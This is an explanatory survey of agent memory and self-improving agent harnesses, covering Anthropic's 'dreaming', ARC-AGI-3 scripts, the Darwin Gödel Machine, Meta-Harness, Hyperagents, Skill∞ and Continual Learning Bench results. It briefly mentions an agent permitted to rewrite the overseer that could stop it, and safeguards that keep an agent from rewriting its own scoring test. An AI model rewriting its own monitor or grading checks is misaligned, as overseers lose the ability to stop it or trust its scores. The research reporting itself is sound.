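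Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes skills during ordinary use. Its instructions are to save one after completing a complicated task, finding a way around an error, or being corrected by the user. It can later edit a few lines of the skill's file or replace all of it. It normally loads only a short description of each skill and opens the full file when needed, so a large library takes up little context. Nobody supplies correct answers in this setting, and the quality of a skill depends on the model's own judgment and on how often the user objects.

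### Anthropic's four layers and dreaming

All of these methods write something down during a task or soon after it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a post from November 6, starts from the difficulty that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's response is to go back over the memory between sessions, when the agent is idle. It calls this dreaming, by analogy with the way a sleeping brain consolidates the day's experience. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean account of the post, sets out the four layers that dreaming works on:

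| Layer | Contents | Use in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Requests, actions and observations | The agent searches them to check what happened |
| Notes | Facts, rules and plans that the agent thought important | The agent opens the relevant files |
| Wiki | Pages on each topic, with links between them | The agent follows links to what it needs |
| Preloaded text | A short summary or index | The software puts it in the context at the start |

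Anthropic first tested notes alone. In one task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for agents with memory, Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, Claude sees the correct one and can write a note. The next question begins in a new session, with only the notes carried over. 박 reports that notes raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5.

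*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, describes how note-taking changed from one model generation to the next. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. It often failed to read its notes, and a one-line instruction to read them first and test its guesses almost doubled its score. Opus 5 was the first model to propose an explanation for a wrong answer, test it, and save the resulting rule with the evidence for it. Newer models needed less direction, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory when Anthropic told them to record only failures. This is compatible with ReasoningBank's result, because ReasoningBank added lessons from failures to lessons from successes.

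The second test was the game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for each battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge. Most of these files soon went out of date. At one point the model spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a page of current goals, and had won four badges. It recorded plans and rules it had tested, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. One rule was to change the timing of button presses after three failed attempts to catch a Pokémon. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so we can't tell from the badges how much its tidier notes helped.

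While playing a game, Claude recorded that a building stood east of a mountain when it was to the west. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, and kept falling down a one-way slope. Anthropic then ran dreaming on that memory folder. Claude compared the notes with the raw records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. In the next game, it crossed the mountain and reached the next city. In a parallel game with the uncorrected note, it fell three times and never reached the city. This is only one error in one game, but it illustrates why an agent should keep its raw records, since Claude would otherwise have had nothing to check its notes against.

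Anthropic had Opus 5 agents build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, the agents wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the files. On 25 questions, answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after all 128. Answers based on search alone met 53%, while those based on search and the finished wiki met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. That saves about 500,000 tokens over the 25 questions, or fewer than 4,000 per building session, so the wiki is unlikely to save more tokens than it took to build unless people keep using it to answer questions.

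Wikis helped most when an answer was spread over several documents. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone on 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which had answers spread out in this way. On another legal task, where a search could usually find each point in a single file, the wiki brought no clear gain. On a third task, Claude wrote at length without condensing the material, and the wiki came to 203 kilobytes, compared with 115 for the source documents.

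With preloaded text, the agent doesn't have to search for information or even know that it exists. But the text, including any mistakes in it, takes up context in every session. Models also follow long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. Much of dreaming at this level consists of moving details to lower layers.

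In the last experiment, Claude improved the instructions for dreaming. Several agents had built a wiki about the contracts in a simulated company purchase, but kept overwriting one another's entries in a shared table of contract terms. A legal brief written from this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude then reviewed the failures, proposed new instructions and rebuilt the wiki with one page per contract, a single agent responsible for each page, and the terms quoted word for word. Coverage rose to 100% (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*). This changed part of f, the procedure that produces updates in the update rule, as well as the notes. The score comes from the same task whose failures guided the changes, so it probably overstates how well the new instructions would work for a different purchase.

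Yang also lists remaining difficulties. Taking notes during a task diverts effort from the task, dreaming requires extra computation and cannot keep rechecking everything, and false or outdated notes still get through. Anthropic doesn't expect memory to replace searching the raw records.

Some developers would rely almost entirely on the raw records. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, published by the company Hatchery, reports that an agent that can search and query its own event log matches or beats specialized memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing to this for strong models. Kumar argues that an agent writing a summary has to guess which details will matter, whereas an agent searching the log can decide once it knows the question. Adding Anthropic's wiki to search did raise the score by eight points, but on a huge collection of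 company documents, which is a different problem from an agent's own history. Kumar doesn't reject summaries, and proposes building them as views on top of a log that never changes. Some independent tests of memory systems also favor keeping the full record.

### Prose or code

An agent can test a program, the last of the five forms, by running it against the record, which it cannot do with notes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows an agent that kept both notes and a program. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, has seven actions and a reset, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that wins one may fail on the next.

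In an earlier design, the agent kept its whole memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as fact from then on. In the new design, the software logs every action and every resulting grid, and the agent has to write scripts to read the log. It keeps these scripts from turn to turn, along with text notes. Wu and colleagues examined seven runs with three models, which completed between 34 and all 183 levels.

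The agents did not build up a library of reusable scripts. Of the 2,319 scripts they wrote before a change of level, they abandoned 1,726 (74%) afterward, rewrote 523, and reused only 70, in whole or in part. Scripts loaded other scripts 630 times, but the loaded script came from an earlier level in only 33 cases. Most scripts had details of the current level built in. For example, a simulator for one game fixed the board at 19 rows and 19 columns, so it was useless when the next level had a different board.

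When the agent wrote a new script, it often carried over the useful knowledge from the old one. In one game, its simulator for level 6 kept the five functions from level 5 that described the game's rules and replaced the four that described what was on the board. The agent lost little by discarding the old script, because it could always work out a missing fact again from the log. Voyager, by contrast, keeps a growing library of Minecraft programs. Those programs remain useful because crafting a pickaxe works the same way in every Minecraft world, whereas the levels in ARC-AGI-3 keep changing.

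The agent added to its notes but never removed old entries. In one game, it first wrote that the player occupied two cells, then added a correction that the player occupied one, then another changing it back to two. The first description was right, but all three stayed in the file, and the agent had to check the log to determine which was correct.

The worst mistakes came from beliefs that were true on one level and false on the next. One game has mirrored controls, and the direction that brings two markers together reverses on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs with Opus 5, the agent kept using level 4's direction on level 5 and failed. In one run, it then corrected the direction in its script, carried the correction into level 6, where it was wrong again, and changed it back. In the other two, it made the direction a required parameter of the script, and on level 6 it tried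 both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

These runs aren't a fair comparison of prose and code, because they differed in model, prompt and settings, and the design all but forced the agent to write scripts. Storing workflows as code also has drawbacks. When *Agent Workflow Memory* offered its workflows as functions, the agent called them in only 18.5% of tasks. A function that fills in a whole flight booking at once can't choose from a list of airports that appears only after someone types the city.

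The parameter that fixed the mirrored controls works like {product} in the kettle workflow, which is written in prose, so prose can include parameters too. Wu and colleagues treat this repair as possible in scripts but not in notes. However, the agent could have written a note to test the direction at the start of every level, though none of the three did. Code makes this omission harder because a function stops with an error if a required value is missing, whereas a note with the previous level's value loads without an error.

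## What changes when an agent can edit its own code?

Prompts, notes and skills reach the model as text, and the model may misread or ignore them. Control code runs either way. In the refund shop, the 30-day rule could move from the prompt into the function that pays refunds:

```
def pay_refund(order):
    if days_since(order.date) > 30 and not order.faulty:
        return "Refused: more than 30 days since purchase"
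    return send_payment(order)
```

The model can still request a late refund, but the function won't pay it.

Control code also determines what happens between calls to the model, so an agent that edits it can add tools, reorder steps or call several models. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes two harnesses that an automatic search found. One, for programming tasks, runs a shell command before the first model call and adds the results to the prompt: the files in the working directory, the installed languages and the available memory. This saves the two to four steps that agents usually spend finding this information. The other, for classifying texts, calls the model twice. After the first call produces a draft label, the code fetches five similar past examples with that label and five with other labels, and the second call keeps or changes the draft. A prompt could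 ask the model to reconsider, but it couldn't supply these examples, because they depend on the draft.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how agents' scores changed when they could edit more of their own harness. They used 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, where the score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with a person. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory during the game, and 77.5 when it could also write skills, tools and code that runs automatically at set points. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions, although on one game being able to edit more lowered its score from 31.8 to 5.5.

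### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for shell commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
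2. Have the parent read the records of its own test runs and propose a feature to add.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the most promising children on a larger set.
5. Store the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise discard it.

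After 80 rounds, the best agent could view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so selection inflated the 38.0% score, as it does for prompt optimizers.

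The choice of parent favors agents with high scores and few children, but every agent always has some chance of being chosen. In a simplified version, an agent's chance is proportional to its weight, which is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent with a score of 0.5 and nine children has a weight of 0.05, and an agent with a score of 0.4 and one child has a weight of 0.2, so the lower-scoring agent is four times as likely to be the next parent.

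Keeping an archive of earlier agents can work better than always building on the current best, because a useful change may lower the score at first. A new editing tool may not raise the score until a later version uses it well. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such dips, at rounds 4 and 56, and a system that built only on its top scorer would have abandoned that line. Scores on a few dozen tasks are also noisy, so the current best may just be lucky.

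Zhang and colleagues found that a version without the archive did worse. But that version always continued from the latest working agent, even after a bad edit, so the comparison doesn't show whether an archive works better than always continuing from the best agent. The GEPA paper made that comparison for prompts, and its Pareto rule produced about twice the gain of always rewriting the best prompt.

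An agent's own score may also poorly predict how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that Ren and colleagues describe, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is.

### Always continuing from the best

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system in which the top-ranked agent so far writes the next one. The system keeps older versions for reference. Half of the ranking depends on test scores, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. The first agent was more elaborate than the Darwin Gödel Machine's and could delegate work to sub-agents. A separate model checked it every 30 seconds and could stop it if it got stuck, though the agent was free to rewrite that overseer too.

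Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The score moved unevenly, from 44% to 27% to 53% in rounds 12 to 14. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, so chance could explain some of these swings but is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The two systems had different starting agents and test samples, so comparing their scores doesn't show which way of choosing a parent is better.

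Both SWE-bench results are now mainly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems would probably have helped both the first agent and the last, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the improvement.

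### Meta-Harness

The agent that makes the edits can also be separate from the one it improves. In Meta-Harness, Claude Code writes harnesses for another model and never changes itself. Each harness is a Python program that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. Meta-Harness tests each one on a set of search tasks and saves its code, scores and full run records in a folder. Claude Code then searches these folders with ordinary file commands and writes the next harness. It can choose any earlier harness as a starting point. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

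Claude Code produced much better harnesses when it could read the full records. On a text classification task, its best harness reached 56.7% accuracy on the search tasks, compared with 41.3% when it could see only the earlier code and scores, and 38.7% when it also had model-written summaries of the runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details needed to diagnose failures.

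The log of a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, shows how Claude Code used these records. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug and added an instruction telling the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Claude Code identified the shared cleanup instruction as the likely problem, suspecting that it made the agent delete files it still needed. It tested the bug fixes without the instruction and got 63.3%, which supported the diagnosis but was still below the original score. After three more failed edits, it left the existing steps alone and added the snapshot of files and languages described earlier, which produced the best candidate in the search.

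The final harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the best of the hand-built harnesses the search started from. The difference is about one and a half tasks out of 89, and the search used those same tasks. On unseen mathematics problems, a different harness that looked up solved examples raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, but ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%.

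Searching for a better harness uses many attempts that the agent could have spent on the tasks directly. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same benchmark, using a similar method for evolving harnesses. Over five rounds of editing, the agents solved an average of 79.0% of tasks at least once. Five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%.

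### Editing the improver

In the update rule, Meta-Harness changes c but not f. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes part of f, because each child uses its new tools to write the next child. But its developers kept fixed the step that turns test records into a proposal, as well as the rules for choosing parents and testing children. The design also relies on the fact that better programming helps with both the test and the self-editing. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

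*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of the system editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The archive works as before, and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents remain fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two jobs at once, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot.

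During these runs, the meta agents added tools for their own work, including a score tracker and a memory. In one memory entry, a meta agent noted that version 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced. According to another entry, a later edit had overcorrected, and the agent then accepted 94% of papers. The next edit tightened the acceptance criteria.

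### What "recursive" would have to mean

"Recursive" can describe several claims of different strength. The weakest is that a system edits its own improvement procedure, which is easy to confirm by reading the code. A stronger claim is that the edited procedure works better, which calls for the comparison of old and revised improvers described earlier. Let J be an agent's score on new tasks and c a fixed starting agent. The gain from an improver f with budget B is then

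G(f) = J(best agent that f produces from c within B) − J(c)

The revised improver f should have a higher G than the original. The two should be compared on new tasks, because an improver could otherwise do well by reusing answers from earlier ones. The strongest claim is that progress accelerates because each improver makes a larger improvement to its successor than the previous one did.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to G. They gave hyperagents from the earlier runs a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the meta agent so it could no longer improve itself. They then measured the gain after 50 rounds. The figures are medians over five runs, on a scale where a perfect grader scores 1.

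| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that it had learned something general about improving agents. But the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its grades in the required format, so part of the 0.620 comes from fixing the format. The test also equalizes the number of rounds but not the amount of computation, and a meta agent that keeps a memory may use more in each round.

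The advantage was also much smaller in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, systems that started with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver gave a head start, but it may not lead to a better final result. Starting from a strong hand-built grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

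### An improver written as a skill

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) puts the improvement procedure into a skill file. This "meta-skill" tells an agent to improve other skills by reading the failed runs, writing one or two candidates, testing them, getting an independent review, and choosing which version to build on. The agent can apply the same procedure to the meta-skill itself. A meta-skill's score is the average gain of the skills it is used to improve. The agent can't edit the scoring code, so it can't raise the score by rewriting the test.

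The most important rewrite changed how the agent handles ties. The original meta-skill allowed the agent to choose a candidate that scored the same as its parent if the change addressed a known failure. While improving a skill for exporting 3D scenes, the agent had accepted two candidates in a row even though the same geometry check kept failing. The revised rule allows a tied candidate only if the record of its run shows progress on the known failure. This raised the meta-skill's score from 0.55 to 0.83.

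In the next round, the agent followed its new rule and proposed another change to the meta-skill, which also scored 0.83. The agent kept this change after confirming progress in the run record, and two more candidates brought no further change. The agent therefore used an improved procedure to carry out the next round of improvement, as recursion requires, but that round didn't raise the score.

Tao and colleagues then used the original and the refined meta-skill to write skills for 83 tasks, with the same model, GPT-6 Luna, and the same limit of four candidates per skill. The agent solved 60.7% of the tasks with skills from the refined meta-skill, 56.4% with human-written skills, 55.9% with skills from the original meta-skill, and 45.5% with no skills. Refining the meta-skill used about as many tokens as improving eleven ordinary skills, which adds less than 15% to the tokens used per skill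 when spread over all 83.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to passing the test at equal cost. The 4.8-point gap amounts to four tasks, with gains in mathematics, media and software engineering and small losses in three other fields. The 3D task seems to appear in both the refinement and the final test, but it could account for at most 1.2 of the 4.8 points.

### Better harness or better model?

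A new model can raise an agent's score without any self-improvement, so a fair comparison has to change the model and the harness separately. Zhang and colleagues did this by running the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best SWE-bench agents on other models:

| Model | First harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
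| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The harness helped all three models, so its improvements weren't specific to the model used in the search. But the gain from a newer model depended on the harness. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 added nothing in the first harness and 9.5 points in the best one, perhaps because the first harness's crude file tool limited both models.

A harness can also make a good model perform worse. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% on competition mathematics and 79% on graduate-level science questions. The first agent that Robeyns and colleagues built around it averaged 76% on the two sets, and rewriting the agent's code brought little improvement. They suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

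Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better harness lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. They used Meta-Harness to optimize a harness for GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. On 100 legal cases that required predicting the criminal charges, the small model scored 16 points higher when each model had one attempt per case. With 64 attempts per case, the large model solved 60 cases at least once, and the small model solved 56, up from 53 in its original harness. Those 56 included 49 of the original 53 and 7 new ones, so the new harness mostly improved reliability.

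A harness can expand what an agent can solve when the agent has to look for information. On a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Across the hard HotpotQA questions, though, the optimized harnesses solved only 71% to 73% within 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the original harness and 78% for a larger model. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that learns from its successes needs at least a few on tasks it could not solve before.

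The model that writes the edits may matter less than the model that uses them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write harness updates for the same agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. On one benchmark, updates from Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, brought a larger gain than those from Claude Opus 4.6. On a tool-use benchmark, the strongest and weakest agents started 36 points apart, while changing the writer moved an agent's score by at most 5.1 points.

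If a much stronger model writes updates that are no more useful than a weaker model's, improving the part of an agent that writes updates may bring little. But all seven models worked from the same instructions and could edit only skills, prompts and memories. Hyperagents and Skill∞ kept the same model and changed how the agent searches for improvements, and both found that this made a difference. The search procedure may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

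## How much do agents gain from what they write down?

An agent's scores can rise over a series of tasks even if the agent has learned nothing. Suppose the refund shop's agent gets 60% of its requests right in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. If most of the harder requests, such as disputes about broken toasters, arrived in the morning, the score of an agent with no memory would have risen too. Extra computation can also raise a score. Writing and reading notes takes extra model calls, and an agent might do as well by using those calls for more attempts. In the Terminal-Bench comparison by Wang and colleagues, five fresh attempts with the original harness solved more tasks than five rounds of harness editing.

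### What a fair test needs

A reset baseline controls for differences in task difficulty. Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks but wipe its saved state before each one, then subtract the resulting score from the score with the state kept. A hard task lowers both scores, so the difference reflects the saved state, though not necessarily the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may carry over its conversation history and tool state as well as its memory, and a positive difference doesn't show which of them helped.

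A fair test also gives the agents with and without memory the same amount of compute, so that the one with memory can't win just by using more. The test uses tasks neither agent has seen, because a saved answer helps only if the same question is asked again.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. On one benchmark in *SCLATE* (2026), every memory setup beat the same harness without memory. But some harnesses already keep notes, and adding a separate memory system to them lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Baseline scores also vary by chance, so the baseline needs repeated runs. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five baseline runs and compares every method with that average.

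### Continual Learning Bench

In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, published a benchmark designed around the reset baseline. It has 301 problems in six sequences, and two or three experts in each field reviewed the designs. Each sequence contains something that an agent can learn only by working through it:

| Domain | Sequence | What an agent can learn |
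|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 bug reports from two Python projects | Where the code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Epidemiology | 20 rounds of survival estimates from five studies | How patients' traits affect survival |
| Databases | 40 questions about product reviews | What the tables and columns contain |
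| Poker | 120 hands against three kinds of opponent | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for three furniture stores | How demand grows by product and city |

In the database sequence, the column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries before it answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, so an agent that remembers the layout scores higher. After question 20, the database changes. For example, electronics get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that follows its notes can still read an outdated price from the old column without getting an error.

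Asawa and colleagues define the gain on each problem as the reward with saved state minus the reward without it. To compare different domains, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (average with state − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 on the database questions when it kept its state and 0.205 when it didn't. The maximum is 1, so it gained 0.346 of a possible 0.795, a normalized gain of 43.6%. For eight of the twelve systems, the table gives the average over all six domains and the cost of one pass through them.

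| What the agent keeps | Model | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code's history, summarized when it gets long | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0's extracted facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
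| ACE's playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The simplest method, leaving the whole history in context, had the highest gain, while ACE cost the most and gained only 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues ran ACE only with GPT-5.4, so its gain should be compared with the 20.1% that GPT-5.4 gained from its whole history. Mem0, a system that extracts separate facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, did as well as the whole history with the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the whole history gained 6.2%, compared with 9.4% for a notepad.

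On the bug reports, ACE earned the highest total reward of all twelve systems, 11.6 out of 19. But 10.0 of that came without any memory, so memory added 1.6.

Notes can also make agents perform much worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) without memory and only 115 with a notepad. Yet the same notepad produced the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting. One likely cause of harm is that agents overreact to recent feedback. After one sales forecasting agent learned that it had overestimated some New York sales, it forecast flat demand for a bed frame, at about 228 a year. The following year it decided that forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year.

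Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without. In poker, subtracting the reported gains from the rewards gives baselines for GPT-5.4 that range from 81 to 142 big blinds depending on the memory system being tested, even though the agent had no memory in any baseline run. That spread is as large as the biggest gain in poker, but it amounts to only about one percentage point in the six-domain average, too little to explain ACE's low position.

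### Results with newer models

The models in that comparison came out between December 2025 and April 2026. In late November, the official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems, with slightly different averages. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, ran the benchmark in October with three newer models and found much the same pattern:

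| What the agent keeps | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 19.1% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| The five most similar past runs | 16.5% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| A prompt that GEPA rewrites after each task | 7.6% | 23.9% | 13.2% |
| Mem0's extracted facts | 10.3% | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 7.3% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| ACE's playbook | 4.2% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
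| ReHarness's revised lessons | 21.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

ReHarness, a method from Xiao and colleagues, corrects lessons after the agent has used them. Suppose an agent sorts some numbers in descending order and saves the lesson "put larger numbers first". Later it retrieves this lesson for a task that asks for ascending order and gets the answer wrong. A model then compares the lesson with the original run and the new failure, and limits the lesson to tasks that ask for descending order. With the revised lessons, agents matched or slightly beat their results with the whole history, and used about a third as many tokens. This suggests that written lessons fall short more because they aren't corrected later than because they are brief.

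The whole history also has less of an advantage outside this benchmark. On a set of long writing tasks, it brought gains of 6.3%, 2.4% and −1.3% with the three models, while ReHarness brought 16.0%, 9.6% and 6.4%. Exact details such as column names may matter less on these tasks than general advice about writing.

### The price of remembering everything

In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 results. The agent either opened a new chat for each question or continued one long chat. The long chat cut Luna's queries from more than four per question to about one, but its correct answers rose only from 65–67 to 74, and the cost rose from about $4.50 to $9.92. Terra's correct answers rose from 63 to 87, and its cost tripled.

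The agent plainly learned the database's layout. But the software resends the whole chat to the model at every step, which raised the cost as Luna's context grew to about 95,000 tokens by the last question. Summarizing the chat whenever it passed 25,000 tokens kept the number of queries low but raised the cost further, to $12.73. Answering every question twice from scratch would have cost no more than Luna's long chat, but Bajaj didn't test whether that would have closed the gap of seven to nine answers. Saving queries is worth more when each query is slow or expensive.

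### Do agents use their lessons?

An agent might get more from raw records than from lessons drawn from them because it mostly ignores the lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering what agents had stored. If an agent relies on a lesson, replacing the lesson with nonsense should change its results. The tests covered four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

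Zhao and colleagues altered the raw runs by deleting the text but leaving its heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting runs from unrelated tasks. They altered the condensed lessons by deleting the text, garbling some words, substituting irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filling the space with symbols.

Tampering with agents' raw runs usually did much more damage than tampering with their lessons. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, agents using the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with their memory intact. Replacing their example runs with unrelated ones cut this to 47.8%, while replacing their lessons with symbols only lowered it to 77.6%. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, showed the same contrast.

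To check whether the raw runs had distracted the agent from the lessons, Zhao and colleagues turned to ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites tested, but garbled lessons, irrelevant remarks and strings of symbols mostly worked about as well as the real ones. They suspect that the agent responds partly to the presence or format of a block of advice, which makes ReasoningBank's gains harder to interpret.

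They offer three explanations for the weak effect of lessons:

- Many lessons are vague or wrong for the situation. One agent typed "Anker chargers" into a shop's search box and took the unrelated products on the page for the results. It then followed a saved lesson about missing results and told the customer there were none. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found several.
- Models give more weight to the current run. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt affected the output, and lessons had little influence in any layer of the model.
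- Some tasks don't need experience. On one set of factual questions, an agent scored 62 with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 after each kind of tampering, whether with raw runs or lessons.

The results show that a better score with lessons doesn't by itself prove that the advice in them was useful, but they don't show that agents ignore everything they write down. The garbling test is the weakest evidence because it left most of the original words readable. Average success rates can also hide effects that cancel out, and the agent that couldn't find the chargers followed its lesson too closely.

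### Testing a lesson before keeping it

GRASP tests each lesson before the agent can rely on it. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, developed it mainly for agents that work with patient records, where a small slip such as a missing date filter spoils the answer. The skill library starts empty, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts 48 training tasks, and a model labels each failure by its cause.
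2. The model proposes up to four edits aimed at the most common causes. Each edit adds, changes or removes one skill.
3. The agent tries up to 36 earlier tasks with the current library, and again with each proposed version. It had previously failed about half of these tasks and passed the other half.
4. The software applies the best edit that passes the acceptance test. If none passes, the library stays as it was.

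Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes, and R the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. An edit passes only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library gives F₀ = 4 and R₀ = 2. GRASP rejects an edit with F = 10 and R = 3, despite its net gain of 5, because it raises the number of regressions from 2 to 3. It accepts an edit with F = 7 and R = 2, which has a net gain of 3. The refund shop's test was stricter because it rejected any edit that broke a working case. GRASP limits only the number of regressions, which makes sense when an agent sometimes fails a task by chance.

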